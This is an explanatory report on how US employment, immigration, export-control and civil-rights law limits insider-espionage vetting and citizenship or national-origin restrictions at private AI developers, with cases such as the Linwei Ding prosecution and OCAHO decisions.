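# Legal limits on background vetting and nationality restrictions for employees of private AI developers

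## How AI developers vet staff and which legal categories of worker matter

Private US companies build many of the world's most capable AI models, and they recruit from all over the world. A company that wants to keep its technology from foreign governments may want to investigate its staff or reserve some jobs for citizens. US employment and immigration statutes limit how far employers may select people by citizenship or ancestry, and consumer-reporting and privacy statutes limit how employers may investigate them. Export controls, by contrast, can forbid some foreign staff from seeing some technology.

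Much of the worry concerns a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Someone who copies the files containing them can run the model without repeating the training. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its weights are high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Chip designs, training methods and unreleased research are also worth stealing. An employee may already have permission to access this material and, unlike an outside hacker, would not need to break in.

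### What developers do now

Developers have tightened their vetting in steps. In June 2024, the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had begun to screen employees and applicants more closely for fear of foreign espionage. The venture capital firm Sequoia encouraged some of the companies it funds to do the same, according to PYMNTS in *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. A year later, SiliconANGLE covered a second report in *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which said that OpenAI had stepped up its vetting again and put stricter controls on sensitive information. OpenAI reportedly accelerated this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

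*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a longer Financial Times account that followed on November 24, 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

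Hiring figures point the same way. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, against 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and OpenAI went from nine to 22 in a year. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, takes these numbers from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs and puts most of the salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. The job descriptions have changed as well. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. By late 2026 it wanted eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, for a post that involves months-long inquiries, interviews with the people concerned and, where necessary, contact with the police. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) describes both advertisements, and also mentions security officers who recommend checks on a person's social life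 and finances, and even lie-detector tests. (That is a recommendation, and nobody should read it as a description of what OpenAI or Anthropic does.)

Anthropic also disclosed the problem to investors in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, as required before it sold shares to the public. In a passage that Constantin quotes, the company says it expects to remain a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warns that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure people after they join.

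The two warnings call for different checks. Verifying applicants' identities raises relatively few legal difficulties, since federal law already requires every employer to examine documents showing identity and permission to work. Pressure on an existing employee is much harder to guard against, because that person's identity is real and their criminal record may well be clean. The relevant facts would be a parent in a country whose government might threaten the family, a debt, or an undisclosed second job. An employer can learn of these only by asking or by monitoring the employee, and asking about parents abroad comes close to asking about national origin.

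### The Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how such a theft can go on for a long time. According to evidence at the trial, Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and then founded his own company in Shanghai. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) gives this chronology.

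The material included designs for the sixth generation of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, according to Lyons's (2026) *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organization, the 2430 Group, helps companies counter economic espionage. Lyons was most struck that Ding openly advertised the stolen designs to investors as what set the new company apart.

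Google caught Ding late, and not through a background check. According to the indictment, Google noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded more files. He told a company investigator that they were meant only as a record of his work at Google, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. It then locked his laptop, searched the network logs and found the uploads from the previous year.

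A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, which the US Department of Justice announced in March 2024 in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, as the department reported in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. On August 20, 2026 the judge overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found that the evidence did not prove Ding intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble",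 according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Some accounts still wrongly describe Ding as a convicted spy. Ding is appealing the theft convictions, and in October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, as MLex noted in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding made the Chinese business connections while already working at Google, so even a thorough check when he was hired could not have found them. Repeated vetting might have, and so might closer monitoring of uploads, the method that eventually worked. The acquittal matters too, because an employer who looks only for links to a foreign state may miss someone who steals to start a company.

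In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive conference room in San Francisco. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes the device as a $14 Chinese-made circuit board, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Ma reports that prosecutors allege the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. If the allegations hold up, a screening program built around China would have focused on the wrong country.

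### How much of the workforce is foreign

A developer could in principle avoid part of this by hiring only Americans, but it would then have far fewer researchers to choose from. Roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in the Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The article also cites data from MacroPolo, a think-tank project that tracked AI researchers, showing that 38 percent of those who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years before.

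Neither figure is enough to answer the legal question. "Foreign-born or foreign-educated" includes naturalized citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied in London, as well as people on temporary visas, and the law treats these groups very differently. Companies do not publish their own numbers. *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic's share-offering documents list immigration limits as a possible constraint on technical hiring but do not give the number of staff affected.

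People who study the threat disagree about how much weight to give nationality. Lyons points out that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law exposes Chinese citizens to imprisonment if they refuse their government's requests, so even a loyal employee may come under pressure. Just Security argues that presuming every foreign national to be a risk would drive researchers abroad, with China the main alternative destination, and lose the advantage the restrictions were meant to protect. Both points can be true. The disagreement is over whether employers can judge individuals well enough to avoid using nationality as a crude proxy for risk, which depends partly on what the law lets them find out.

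### What a security clearance is

The US government handles the same problem with its own secrets through security clearances, which are official decisions that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. The levels are confidential, secret and top secret, with further compartments above them. About four million people hold clearances, according to Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, in Kelly and Shlegeris's *[Fireside Chat] Control &amp; Computer Security*. Investigators may go back to the applicant's eighteenth birthday and interview neighbors. They look for past addresses and foreign friends, and Kelly says it is convenient when a recruit has never left the country.

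Only the federal government can grant a clearance. For most employees of private contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates and decides, applying published criteria that include foreign influence and financial trouble. Before a company can apply for its own clearance, a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor it and show that it needs classified information for a contract or a similar government purpose. Once cleared, the company may put forward only employees who need classified access for that work. The rules expressly forbid it to build up a reserve of cleared staff.

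A developer with no classified contract normally cannot get security clearances for its staff. Even a developer that has such a contract can get them only for the people who work on it, not for the hundreds who train its commercial models, because model weights are not ordinarily classified. The government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Clearances are also limited to US citizens, although a non-citizen with rare expertise can occasionally receive a limited authorization. Even someone who has held a green card for twenty years does not qualify for an ordinary clearance.

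A private developer can still do clearance-like vetting, in which it asks the government's questions and applies the government's criteria itself, without granting a clearance. A company that does this is an ordinary employer. Its legal position is very different from that of a federal agency, which decides on access to classified information under presidential authority and special rules.

### Categories of worker

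Whether an AI developer may treat two candidates differently often depends on their immigration status. Five categories cover nearly everyone it employs in the United States.

| Category | Who belongs to it | Status under export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | A person who is American by birth or parentage, or who has naturalized | U.S. person |
| Lawful permanent resident | A green-card holder, who may live and work in the country indefinitely | U.S. person |
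| Refugee | A person whom the government admitted from abroad because of persecution, or a well-founded fear of it | U.S. person |
| Asylee | A person who received protection on the same grounds after reaching the United States | U.S. person |
| Visa holder | A person whom the government admitted for a limited time and purpose, for instance on an H-1B visa for skilled work | Foreign person |

The right-hand column uses export-control terms. A U.S. person is a citizen or national, a lawful permanent resident, a refugee or an asylee. ("National" adds a small group, mainly people born in American Samoa, who owe allegiance to the United States but are not citizens.) Any other individual is a foreign person. Tax law and surveillance law define "U.S. person" somewhat differently.

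Some cases are less obvious than the table suggests. An engineer who was born in Shanghai and naturalized last year is a U.S. person. A British researcher on an H-1B visa is a foreign person, even though Britain is a close U.S. ally. A Chinese researcher who has waited years for a green card is also a foreign person, and becomes a U.S. person on the day the government approves it, although the researcher's family ties and finances have not changed. An asylum applicant with a work permit remains a foreign person until the government grants the claim.

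The categories therefore reflect legal status and are a poor measure of whether someone is likely to steal. They also leave out national origin, the country a person or their ancestors come from, which naturalization does not change. Immigration law uses a related term, "protected individual", for workers it protects from discrimination based on citizenship status. This group is nearly the same as "U.S. persons", but it excludes some permanent residents who delay applying for citizenship.

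### The bodies of law

Three statutes bear on whom a developer may hire:

- Section 1324b of the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing.
- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin.
- Section 1981, a statute from the Reconstruction era, guarantees equal rights to make contracts, including contracts of employment, and bears on discrimination by alienage, the condition of not being a citizen.

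Two sets of export rules bear on whom it may give access:

- The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department runs for civilian and dual-use items, treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, and the department relied on export controls in June 2026 when it barred foreign persons from two Anthropic models.
- The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs, impose similar and often stricter controls on military items and the technical data that go with them.

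The remaining laws bear on how it may investigate:

- The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs background reports that an employer buys from outside firms.
- California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) sets stricter terms for such reports in the state where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.
- Federal and state laws on lie detectors, disability and privacy limit what an employer may ask, test or monitor for itself.

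## Discrimination by citizenship status under immigration law

Congress enacted Section 1324b in 1986, in the same law that first punished employers for knowingly hiring people without permission to work. Supporters of the section feared that employers would respond to these penalties by turning away anyone who seemed foreign. The section is the most direct legal obstacle to an "Americans only" policy at an AI company because it deals with citizenship status itself.

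The U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality* (2020) bars employers from discriminating against anyone with permission to work because of national origin, or against a protected individual because of citizenship status. The ban covers hiring, recruitment or referral for a fee, and discharge. Employers with three or fewer employees are exempt, but part-timers count toward that number under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unfair Immigration-Related Employment Practices* (2017), so the exemption covers only the smallest startups. The national-origin provision matters little to developers because such claims against employers with 15 or more staff fall under Title VII.

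### Intent without hostility

The regulations define discrimination as intentionally treating someone differently because of citizenship status or national origin, regardless of the explanation or whether the employer feels any hostility. When the Justice Department published them in the Federal Register (2016), it refused to add a good-faith defense. It relied partly on a 2014 decision about Life Generations, a healthcare company whose human resources staff had no ill will toward foreign-born employees. The judge found an intent to discriminate because the outcome would have been different if the foreign-born and native-born employees had been reversed.

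A developer that turns down green-card holders for fear of espionage also treats them differently because of their citizenship status, and that fear is not a defense.

The department did agree with its critics that a neutral rule does not violate the section merely because it excludes more non-citizens than citizens. So a developer can reject a permanent resident who concealed a second job, provided it would reject a citizen who did the same. It could even insist on seven years of checkable employment history, which would probably screen out more immigrants, unless it adopted the rule in order to screen them out. (Title VII is less forgiving of such rules.)

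"Hiring" in the regulations covers the whole process of recruitment, selection and onboarding, which would include any investigation before the first day of work. A developer that investigated permanent residents for three months and citizens for three days would therefore appear to discriminate in hiring under the regulatory definitions, even if it hired everyone who passed.

An older decision points the other way. In *United States of America v. Patrol & Guard Enterprises, Inc*, the government alleged that a New York security company demanded naturalization certificates from citizens who seemed foreign-born. Administrative law judge Morse (2000) found the claim inadequate because the government had not identified any qualified applicant whom the company refused to hire. But the ruling came 16 years before the current definitions, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

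### Who is a protected individual

Protected individuals are citizens and nationals, most permanent residents, refugees, asylees, and a small group with temporary residence under legalization programs from the 1980s. Because citizens are protected, the section also forbids favoring foreign workers over Americans. Facebook reached a $14 million settlement with the Justice and Labor Departments over its alleged H-1B and green-card practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* (2022). In 2025 an administrative law judge let a citizenship-status claim against Meta, Facebook's parent company, go forward, according to a Justice Department digest.

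Visa holders are not on the list of protected individuals, so if a developer refuses every applicant on an H-1B visa because of that status, those applicants have no claim under Section 1324b. The same is true of foreign students working under temporary permits and people whose asylum applications are pending. The section still protects them all against retaliation, because that protection covers "any individual". For example, a visa holder who testifies for a colleague in a Section 1324b case has a claim if the employer punishes them for testifying.

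Permanent residents lose the section's protection if they do not apply for naturalization within six months of first becoming eligible through length of residence, which usually takes five years. A researcher who received a green card in March 2020 would ordinarily become eligible in March 2025 and lose protection in September 2025 if they had not applied. Someone who applies on time also loses protection if they have not become a citizen within two years, unless they are actively pursuing the application. The government's processing time does not count toward the two years.

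Under the section's wording, a green card holder's protected status depends on when the holder became eligible to naturalize and what steps the holder then took to do so. People confuse this rule with the validity of the card. In a case before the Justice Department's Office of the Chief Administrative Hearing Officer (OCAHO, 2024), a worker argued that his protected status was unaffected because his green card had no expiration date. Workers must also show that they qualify for protection. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that a judge dismissed a citizenship-status claim in *Usifo v. Truveta* (2025) because the complainant had not pleaded that she was a protected individual.

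Some permanent residents deliberately put off applying for citizenship. China, for instance, does not recognize dual nationality, so an engineer who wants to remain a Chinese citizen may choose never to naturalize. Export controls would still treat that engineer as a U.S. person, but Section 1324b would no longer bar an employer from rejecting the engineer for not being a citizen.

A developer would still find it hard to base a policy on this gap. A rule against all permanent residents would also exclude those who are still protected, and to tell the two groups apart, the company would have to ask each job applicant when they became eligible for naturalization and whether they had applied for it. The gap is more useful as a defense after someone has brought a claim.

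### Assignments and access

Title VII covers pay, promotion and working conditions as well as hiring and firing. Section 1324b is narrower, which matters to a company that is willing to employ a non-citizen but wants to deny that person access to its model weights.

OCAHO applied the limit in *Angulo v. Securitas Security Services USA, Inc.* (2015). Nicasio Angulo, an armed guard and U.S. citizen, complained that the company assigned him to commercial sites instead of better-paid county ones. The judge held that the section does not cover work assignments, shifts, pay or a hostile workplace.

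Angulo also argued that the assignments amounted to "indirect" firing. The law recognizes a similar claim, constructive discharge, when working conditions become so intolerable that a reasonable person would have to resign. The judge cited a federal appeals case about a customs agent whose employer retaliated by moving him from a supervisory job in Oregon to a non-supervisory one in Virginia, which did not meet this high standard. An AI researcher who loses access to the best project but keeps the same salary and has other real work would have little chance of proving constructive discharge.

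Under the statute, a judge may order an employer to lift restrictions on an employee's "assignments, work shifts, or movements", which fits awkwardly with this reading. This remedy is most likely to be used in retaliation cases, since the ban on retaliation is not limited to hiring and discharge. If a developer took an engineer off a project because she had filed a charge, a judge could order it to put her back.

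### When the law requires discrimination

Security-minded employers most often invoke the exception in paragraph (a)(2)(C). It permits citizenship-status discrimination when a law, regulation, executive order, or federal, state or local government contract requires it. Each part of this exception is narrower than it may seem.

The requirement has to come from a government. The wishes of a customer or investor do not qualify, and neither does the developer's own security policy, however sensible. In a letter, the U.S. Department of Justice (2010) answered a lawyer whose client made castings for a defense contractor. The contractor wanted only citizens to inspect the castings, possibly because of a government contract that the client could not see. The department would not rule on the particular facts, but said that an employer must examine the contract itself and show that it requires the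 restriction. It suggested asking the contractor's contracting officer. An AI company that supplies a model to a defense contractor could easily face the same problem, and would need to see the clause requiring the restriction.

In principle, a state law can be enough for the exception to apply. In the *Patrol & Guard* case, New York required security guards to be citizens or permanent residents. Judge Morse suggested that the exception might well cover the company's conduct, but decided that part of the case on another ground.

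The requirement also has to apply to the particular position. The department wrote, in older letters attached to its 2010 reply, that a citizens-only rule for some jobs does not justify one for technical staff on other contracts or for cafeteria workers. An employer should consider the wording of the restriction, the kind of work, where and with whom the employee does it, and the layout of the site. A developer could reserve jobs on a classified project for citizens if the contract said so, but it could not extend the rule to everyone training commercial models in the same building, unless perhaps the layout made it impossible to keep them away from the classified work.

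Finally, the restriction must be compulsory. If a contract lets non-citizens see restricted information after a longer background check, the employer must let them go through the check. Employers also usually cannot rely on export controls to exclude permanent residents, refugees or asylees, because the export rules give them the same access as citizens. Two large law firms got this wrong. Clifford Chance paid $132,000 after restricting who could review documents under ITAR. *Hiring U.S. Citizens Only For ITAR Compliance* (Ring and Khalid, 2018) attributes the case to an overly restrictive reading of the rules. Arnold & Porter made a similar mistake in good faith, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, which required the firm to log clients' requests for citizenship restrictions and to cite the law or quote the contract behind each one. AI developers could usefully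 keep a similar log.

Some restrictions do qualify. A government contract may require staff to hold security clearances, which in practice limits those jobs to citizens. In July 2024 guidance, the law firm Covington also includes agreements with CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, because these agreements can restrict who a company employs in sensitive roles.

The law is less clear when an employer asks for a clearance on its own initiative, as a sign of trustworthiness. OpenAI's advertisement for an insider-risk investigator asked for one, and if a government contract requires it for that post, the exception applies. Without such a contract, an employer could argue that it wants the completed investigation and the experience, and that the section does not cover neutral criteria. A permanent resident could answer that eligibility for a clearance depends on citizenship,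 so requiring one amounts to excluding non-citizens. The resident's argument looks at least as strong, and a developer could avoid the dispute by asking for equivalent experience.

The Attorney General can also permit discrimination by determining that it is essential for an employer to do business with a government agency. In theory, the executive branch could use this power to exempt jobs at a particular developer without new legislation, but only where the developer's government business depends on the discrimination.

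### Preferring an equally qualified citizen

An employer may prefer a citizen or national over an alien, even where no law requires it, "if the two individuals are equally qualified". This preference works only as a tie-breaker between two people and does not permit a general policy of favoring Americans.

The employer must have assessed both applicants, so the provision cannot justify ignoring non-citizens' applications. It covers hiring, recruitment and referral but not discharge, so a company cannot use it to choose whom to lay off. It also helps only citizens and nationals, so an employer cannot use it to prefer a green-card holder over an asylee.

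The preference for a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen is probably of little use for research jobs. Two candidates for a post in model training will have different publications, skills and references, and a rejected permanent resident with the stronger record would have good evidence that the two were not equally qualified. The preference is easier to defend when a developer hires many people using a standard test, for example as data-center technicians.

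### Demands for documents

Employers must check a worker's identity and permission to work, and record the check on a federal form, the I-9. The worker chooses which documents to show from official lists. The worker can show one document that proves both, such as a U.S. passport or a green card, or two documents, one that proves identity, such as a driver's license, and one that proves permission to work, such as a Social Security card.

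An employer commits document abuse (an "unfair documentary practice" in the regulations) if, to discriminate by citizenship status or national origin, it asks for more or different documents than the law requires for this check or rejects ones that reasonably appear genuine. In the Federal Register notice, the Justice Department discussed a manager who, in a friendly conversation, notices that a new employee is a permanent resident and asks for the green card. That may break the law if the manager does not also ask citizens for a specific document. Covington reports that General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty in 2023 after requiring permanent residents to produce an unexpired foreign passport. The company had combined its I-9 checks with its export-control checks.

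Because document abuse depends on the purpose of a request, security teams can ask for some documents without committing it. Angulo complained that people asked for his papers almost daily, but the judge found no document abuse because the papers, such as his guard license and firearms permit, had nothing to do with permission to work. In *Patrol & Guard*, the company allegedly demanded a green card before it would hand over an application. That was not document abuse either, because New York's licensing rules required the inquiry and the I-9 comes only after a decision to hire.

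A developer's security staff could likewise ask to see passports to check travel history, if they kept the request separate from the I-9. But if they asked only non-citizen applicants, they would again be treating people differently in hiring.

### Enforcement and penalties

The Immigrant and Employee Rights Section of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division enforces the statute. A worker has 180 days to file a charge. The Section then has 120 days to investigate and decide whether to file a complaint with an administrative law judge at the Office of the Chief Administrative Hearing Officer (OCAHO). If it does not file one, a worker who alleges intentional discrimination can generally file their own complaint with the judge within 90 days of receiving the Section's notice. The losing party can ask a federal court of appeals to review the judge's decision. The Section can also open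 an investigation without a charge, so a public job advertisement may be enough to prompt one.

The statute sets civil penalties of $250 to $2,000 per person for a first order, rising to between $3,000 and $10,000 for repeat offenders. Penalties for document abuse are $100 to $1,000. Inflation adjustments have raised all of these amounts, but they are still small compared with an AI company's payroll. A judge can also order the employer to hire the rejected applicant and award back pay.

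Back pay for a senior researcher could far exceed any penalty. But the judge must deduct what the person earned elsewhere, or could have earned with reasonable diligence, and good AI researchers seldom stay unemployed for long. The investigation, an order to hire, and years of supervised staff training and record-keeping may deter employers more than the money.

### Four decisions

A developer may not advertise a job protecting its model weights as "U.S. citizens only" unless a law or government contract requires the restriction. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, paid $37,008 in 2021 after the Justice Department concluded that it had reserved 12 mechanics' jobs for citizens because it misread ITAR.

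Employers may also have to pay people who never applied. The Arnold & Porter settlement offered up to $2,200 each to eligible lawyers whom the restriction had deterred from applying. The law may be less settled on how far an advertisement is itself a violation, since a judge in 2025 wanted more briefing on "advertising discrimination", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Where a contract requires citizenship, the U.S. Department of Justice (2012) recommends telling applicants this in a sentence that refers to the contract and to "this specific position".

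Suppose the developer rejects an engineer from Iran who has been granted asylum. If it rejects her because she is not a citizen, the rejection is unlawful unless an equally qualified citizen got the job or the exception applied. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 over alleged discrimination against asylees and refugees. If the developer instead rejects her because her parents still live in Tehran, and would treat a citizen with parents there the same way, it has not discriminated by citizenship status. She may still have a national-origin claim under Title VII.

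A developer can refuse an H-1B worker much more easily under this section, because the worker is not a protected individual. The developer needs no exception and does not have to show that another candidate was better qualified. It could also limit a job to "U.S. persons", since that group includes every protected individual. But it could still face claims under other statutes. Rejecting Chinese H-1B applicants while hiring British ones could lead to a Title VII claim, and refusing someone based on alienage could lead to a claim under Section 1981.

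The last decision is to keep a permanent resident off one sensitive project. Its legality under Section 1324b depends largely on whether the developer already employs the person. *Chao v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (Morse, 1995) concerned a green-card holder whose team was moving to Edwards Air Force Base to work on a military transport plane. Shong Long Chao said the company dropped him from the move because he was not a citizen. The judge ruled for the company, partly because the dispute concerned "managerial actions short of failure to hire or unlawful discharge". On that reasoning, a developer can deny a permanent resident on its staff access to model weights without violating Section 1324b, though other civil-rights laws may still apply.

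Excluding someone from a project can be citizenship-status discrimination when the project is the whole job. Temitope Ogunrinu, a lawyer registered with a staffing agency, lost a two-week assignment at Arnold & Porter when she would not confirm that she held only U.S. citizenship. The firm and the agency admitted liability for citizenship-status discrimination, and the OCAHO judge entered a finding against both in *Ogunrinu v. Law Resources & Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer LLP* (2020). An AI developer that hires outside testers for a single model would face the same problem if it turned away permanent residents or dual citizens of the United States and another country.

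Denying an employee access to a project can also lead to a discharge. Chao was laid off nine months after his transfer was cancelled, and he argued that the cancellation had led to the layoff. The judge rejected this argument because the evidence showed that the company had laid off 118 people in an order set by a union seniority agreement. AI companies rarely have such agreements. If a developer barred a permanent resident from its main project because of his citizenship status and later dismissed him for lack of work, he would have a better case than Chao did. However, he would need to file a charge after the dismissal. The judge also held it against Chao that he had filed his charge eight months too early.

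## Discrimination by national origin, race and alienage under civil rights law

A developer can comply with Section 1324b and still violate older civil rights statutes. Title VII forbids discrimination by race and national origin but does not mention citizenship. In 1973 the Supreme Court considered whether it also covered a rule against noncitizens.

### Citizenship and national origin

Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, applied for a job as a seamstress at Farah Manufacturing in July 1969. The company rejected her because of its longstanding policy against employing aliens. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company in *Espinoza v. Farah Mfg. Co.* (1973), holding that "national origin" means the country where a person was born or their ancestors came from. One reason was that the federal government had barred aliens from its own competitive examinations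 since 1914. Congress had left that practice alone when it banned national-origin discrimination, so the justices doubted that Congress meant to stop private employers from doing the same.

The composition of Farah's workforce also supported the company's case. People of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96 percent of its San Antonio employees, and the person it hired instead of Espinoza was a citizen with a Spanish surname.

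Under the ruling, a citizenship rule still violates Title VII if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin, for instance when an employer uses citizenship as a pretext. Title VII also protects noncitizens. For example, the Court said an employer could not hire aliens of Anglo-Saxon background but refuse those of Mexican or Spanish ancestry.

Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that only people born abroad can be aliens, so a rule against aliens favors the native-born in practice. The majority answered that Congress, not the employer, decides how hard it is to naturalize. In 1986 Congress prohibited much of this citizenship discrimination through Section 1324b, which is part of immigration law, and left Title VII as the Court had read it.

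A developer that rejected all noncitizens would therefore have a defense under Title VII, though usually not under Section 1324b. A developer that hires British and Canadian visa holders but refuses Chinese ones is in a weaker position, because its rule closely resembles the Court's example. Nearly all Chinese citizens were born in China or have Chinese parents, so the rule would exclude almost the same people as a rule about national origin, even if the developer said it was selecting by current citizenship rather than birthplace.

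Even a lawful decision can look unlawful if the employer explains it badly. Akin Gump's *DOJ Civil Rights Division Underscores Risk of Discrimination Claims* (2016) gives the example of a manager who says the company did not hire someone "because he is Chinese". The manager may have meant that export controls restricted what a Chinese citizen could see, but the applicant may reasonably take this as a remark about his origins.

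### A naturalized citizen born in China

Title VII's protection is clearest for someone like an engineer who was born in Shanghai and became a U.S. citizen last year. A developer that rejects her over her background cannot cite her citizenship as the reason, since a candidate from Ohio has the same citizenship. Export controls treat both as U.S. persons, and both would meet a citizenship requirement in a government contract. If the developer has no complaint about her conduct or qualifications, the remaining difference is where she was born, and Title VII forbids the developer to reject her for that.

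An engineer born in California to Chinese parents has much the same claim, because national origin includes ancestry. Either engineer could also claim race discrimination if the developer objected to people of Chinese descent, and employers have fewer defenses to a race claim.

An employer can be liable for national origin discrimination even if it is mistaken about the person's origin. In November 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued a one-page document on national origin discrimination. Its definition, which Paretti and Asghar quote, includes treating people unfavorably because of their accent or because they "appear to be of a certain ethnic background". So a security team that singled out a Korean American because it took him for Chinese could not use the mistake as a defense.

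The case is harder if the developer objects to the Shanghai-born engineer's relatives or property abroad, because these are facts about an individual that often correlate with national origin.

### Disparate treatment

An employer commits disparate treatment when it intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Suppose a developer scores applicants for trustworthiness out of 100, deducts 15 points for birth in China and rejects anyone below 70. If two engineers each score 80 before the deduction, the one born in Ohio gets the job, while the one born in Shanghai falls to 65 and is rejected. She needs no statistics about other applicants to show disparate treatment, because the deduction caused her rejection.

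If she had earned only 68 points because she could not account for six months of her career, she would have failed even without the deduction. Title VII, which is in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, would still make the decision unlawful if national origin was "a motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. But if the developer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, the court cannot award damages or order it to hire her. The court can still forbid the practice and make the developer pay her lawyers.

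The deduction may also be unlawful under a separate provision of Title VII, which forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or national origin. A numerical score that decides who gets hired looks very much like a test, though a developer might dispute that a security rating is one.

Employers rarely record that they marked an applicant down for birthplace, so a rejected applicant more often has to prove intent indirectly, with evidence that the company hired someone similar from another background, gave shifting explanations or investigated some groups more thoroughly than others. The company's records would show how long it spent checking each person.

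Title VII also covers access to projects, which Section 1324b often does not. Title VII forbids discrimination in the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment", and in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer needs to show only some harm, not significant harm. A developer that kept a Chinese-born citizen on full pay but barred her from its model weights because of her birthplace would therefore face a serious claim. She could probably show enough harm from losing the most interesting work and the promotions that tend to follow it.

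The statute bars employers from using "business necessity" as a defense to a claim of intentional discrimination, so even a sincere fear of espionage does not excuse marking someone down for their birthplace.

### Disparate impact

A neutral rule can also violate Title VII, even without proof of intent to discriminate, if it excludes one group much more than others and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court first recognized this theory, called disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither, which excluded many Black workers. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

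Suppose a developer requires seven years of employment history that its screening firm can confirm. Of 200 applicants born in the United States who meet the job's other requirements, 180 (90 percent) satisfy the rule. Of 100 equally qualified applicants born in China, 54 satisfy it, because Chinese employers often do not answer the firm's letters. The pass rate for applicants born in China is therefore 60 percent of the rate for those born in the United States. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 80 percent generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

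The case would then go through three steps:

1. The applicants must prove that the seven-year rule itself causes the difference. The developer might reply that the rule penalizes time spent abroad and has nothing to do with origin, since an American who had worked in Beijing would fail too.
2. The developer must show that the rule is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Its case would be better for an engineer who can copy model weights than for a recruiter who cannot.
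3. The applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that works as well and excludes fewer people, if the developer refuses to adopt it. Suppose the firm accepted tax records and interviews with former colleagues for years spent abroad, and 81 of the 100 Chinese-born applicants then passed. The ratio would rise to 90 percent, and the developer would have to explain why it could not rely on such evidence.

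Clearance-like vetting complicates the first step because applicants must normally show which practice caused the difference, and this vetting often combines a questionnaire, an interview and an investigator's overall judgment. But if applicants prove that the elements "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A developer that records separate reasons for each rejection can better defend the parts that work, although the records also give rejected applicants more to examine.

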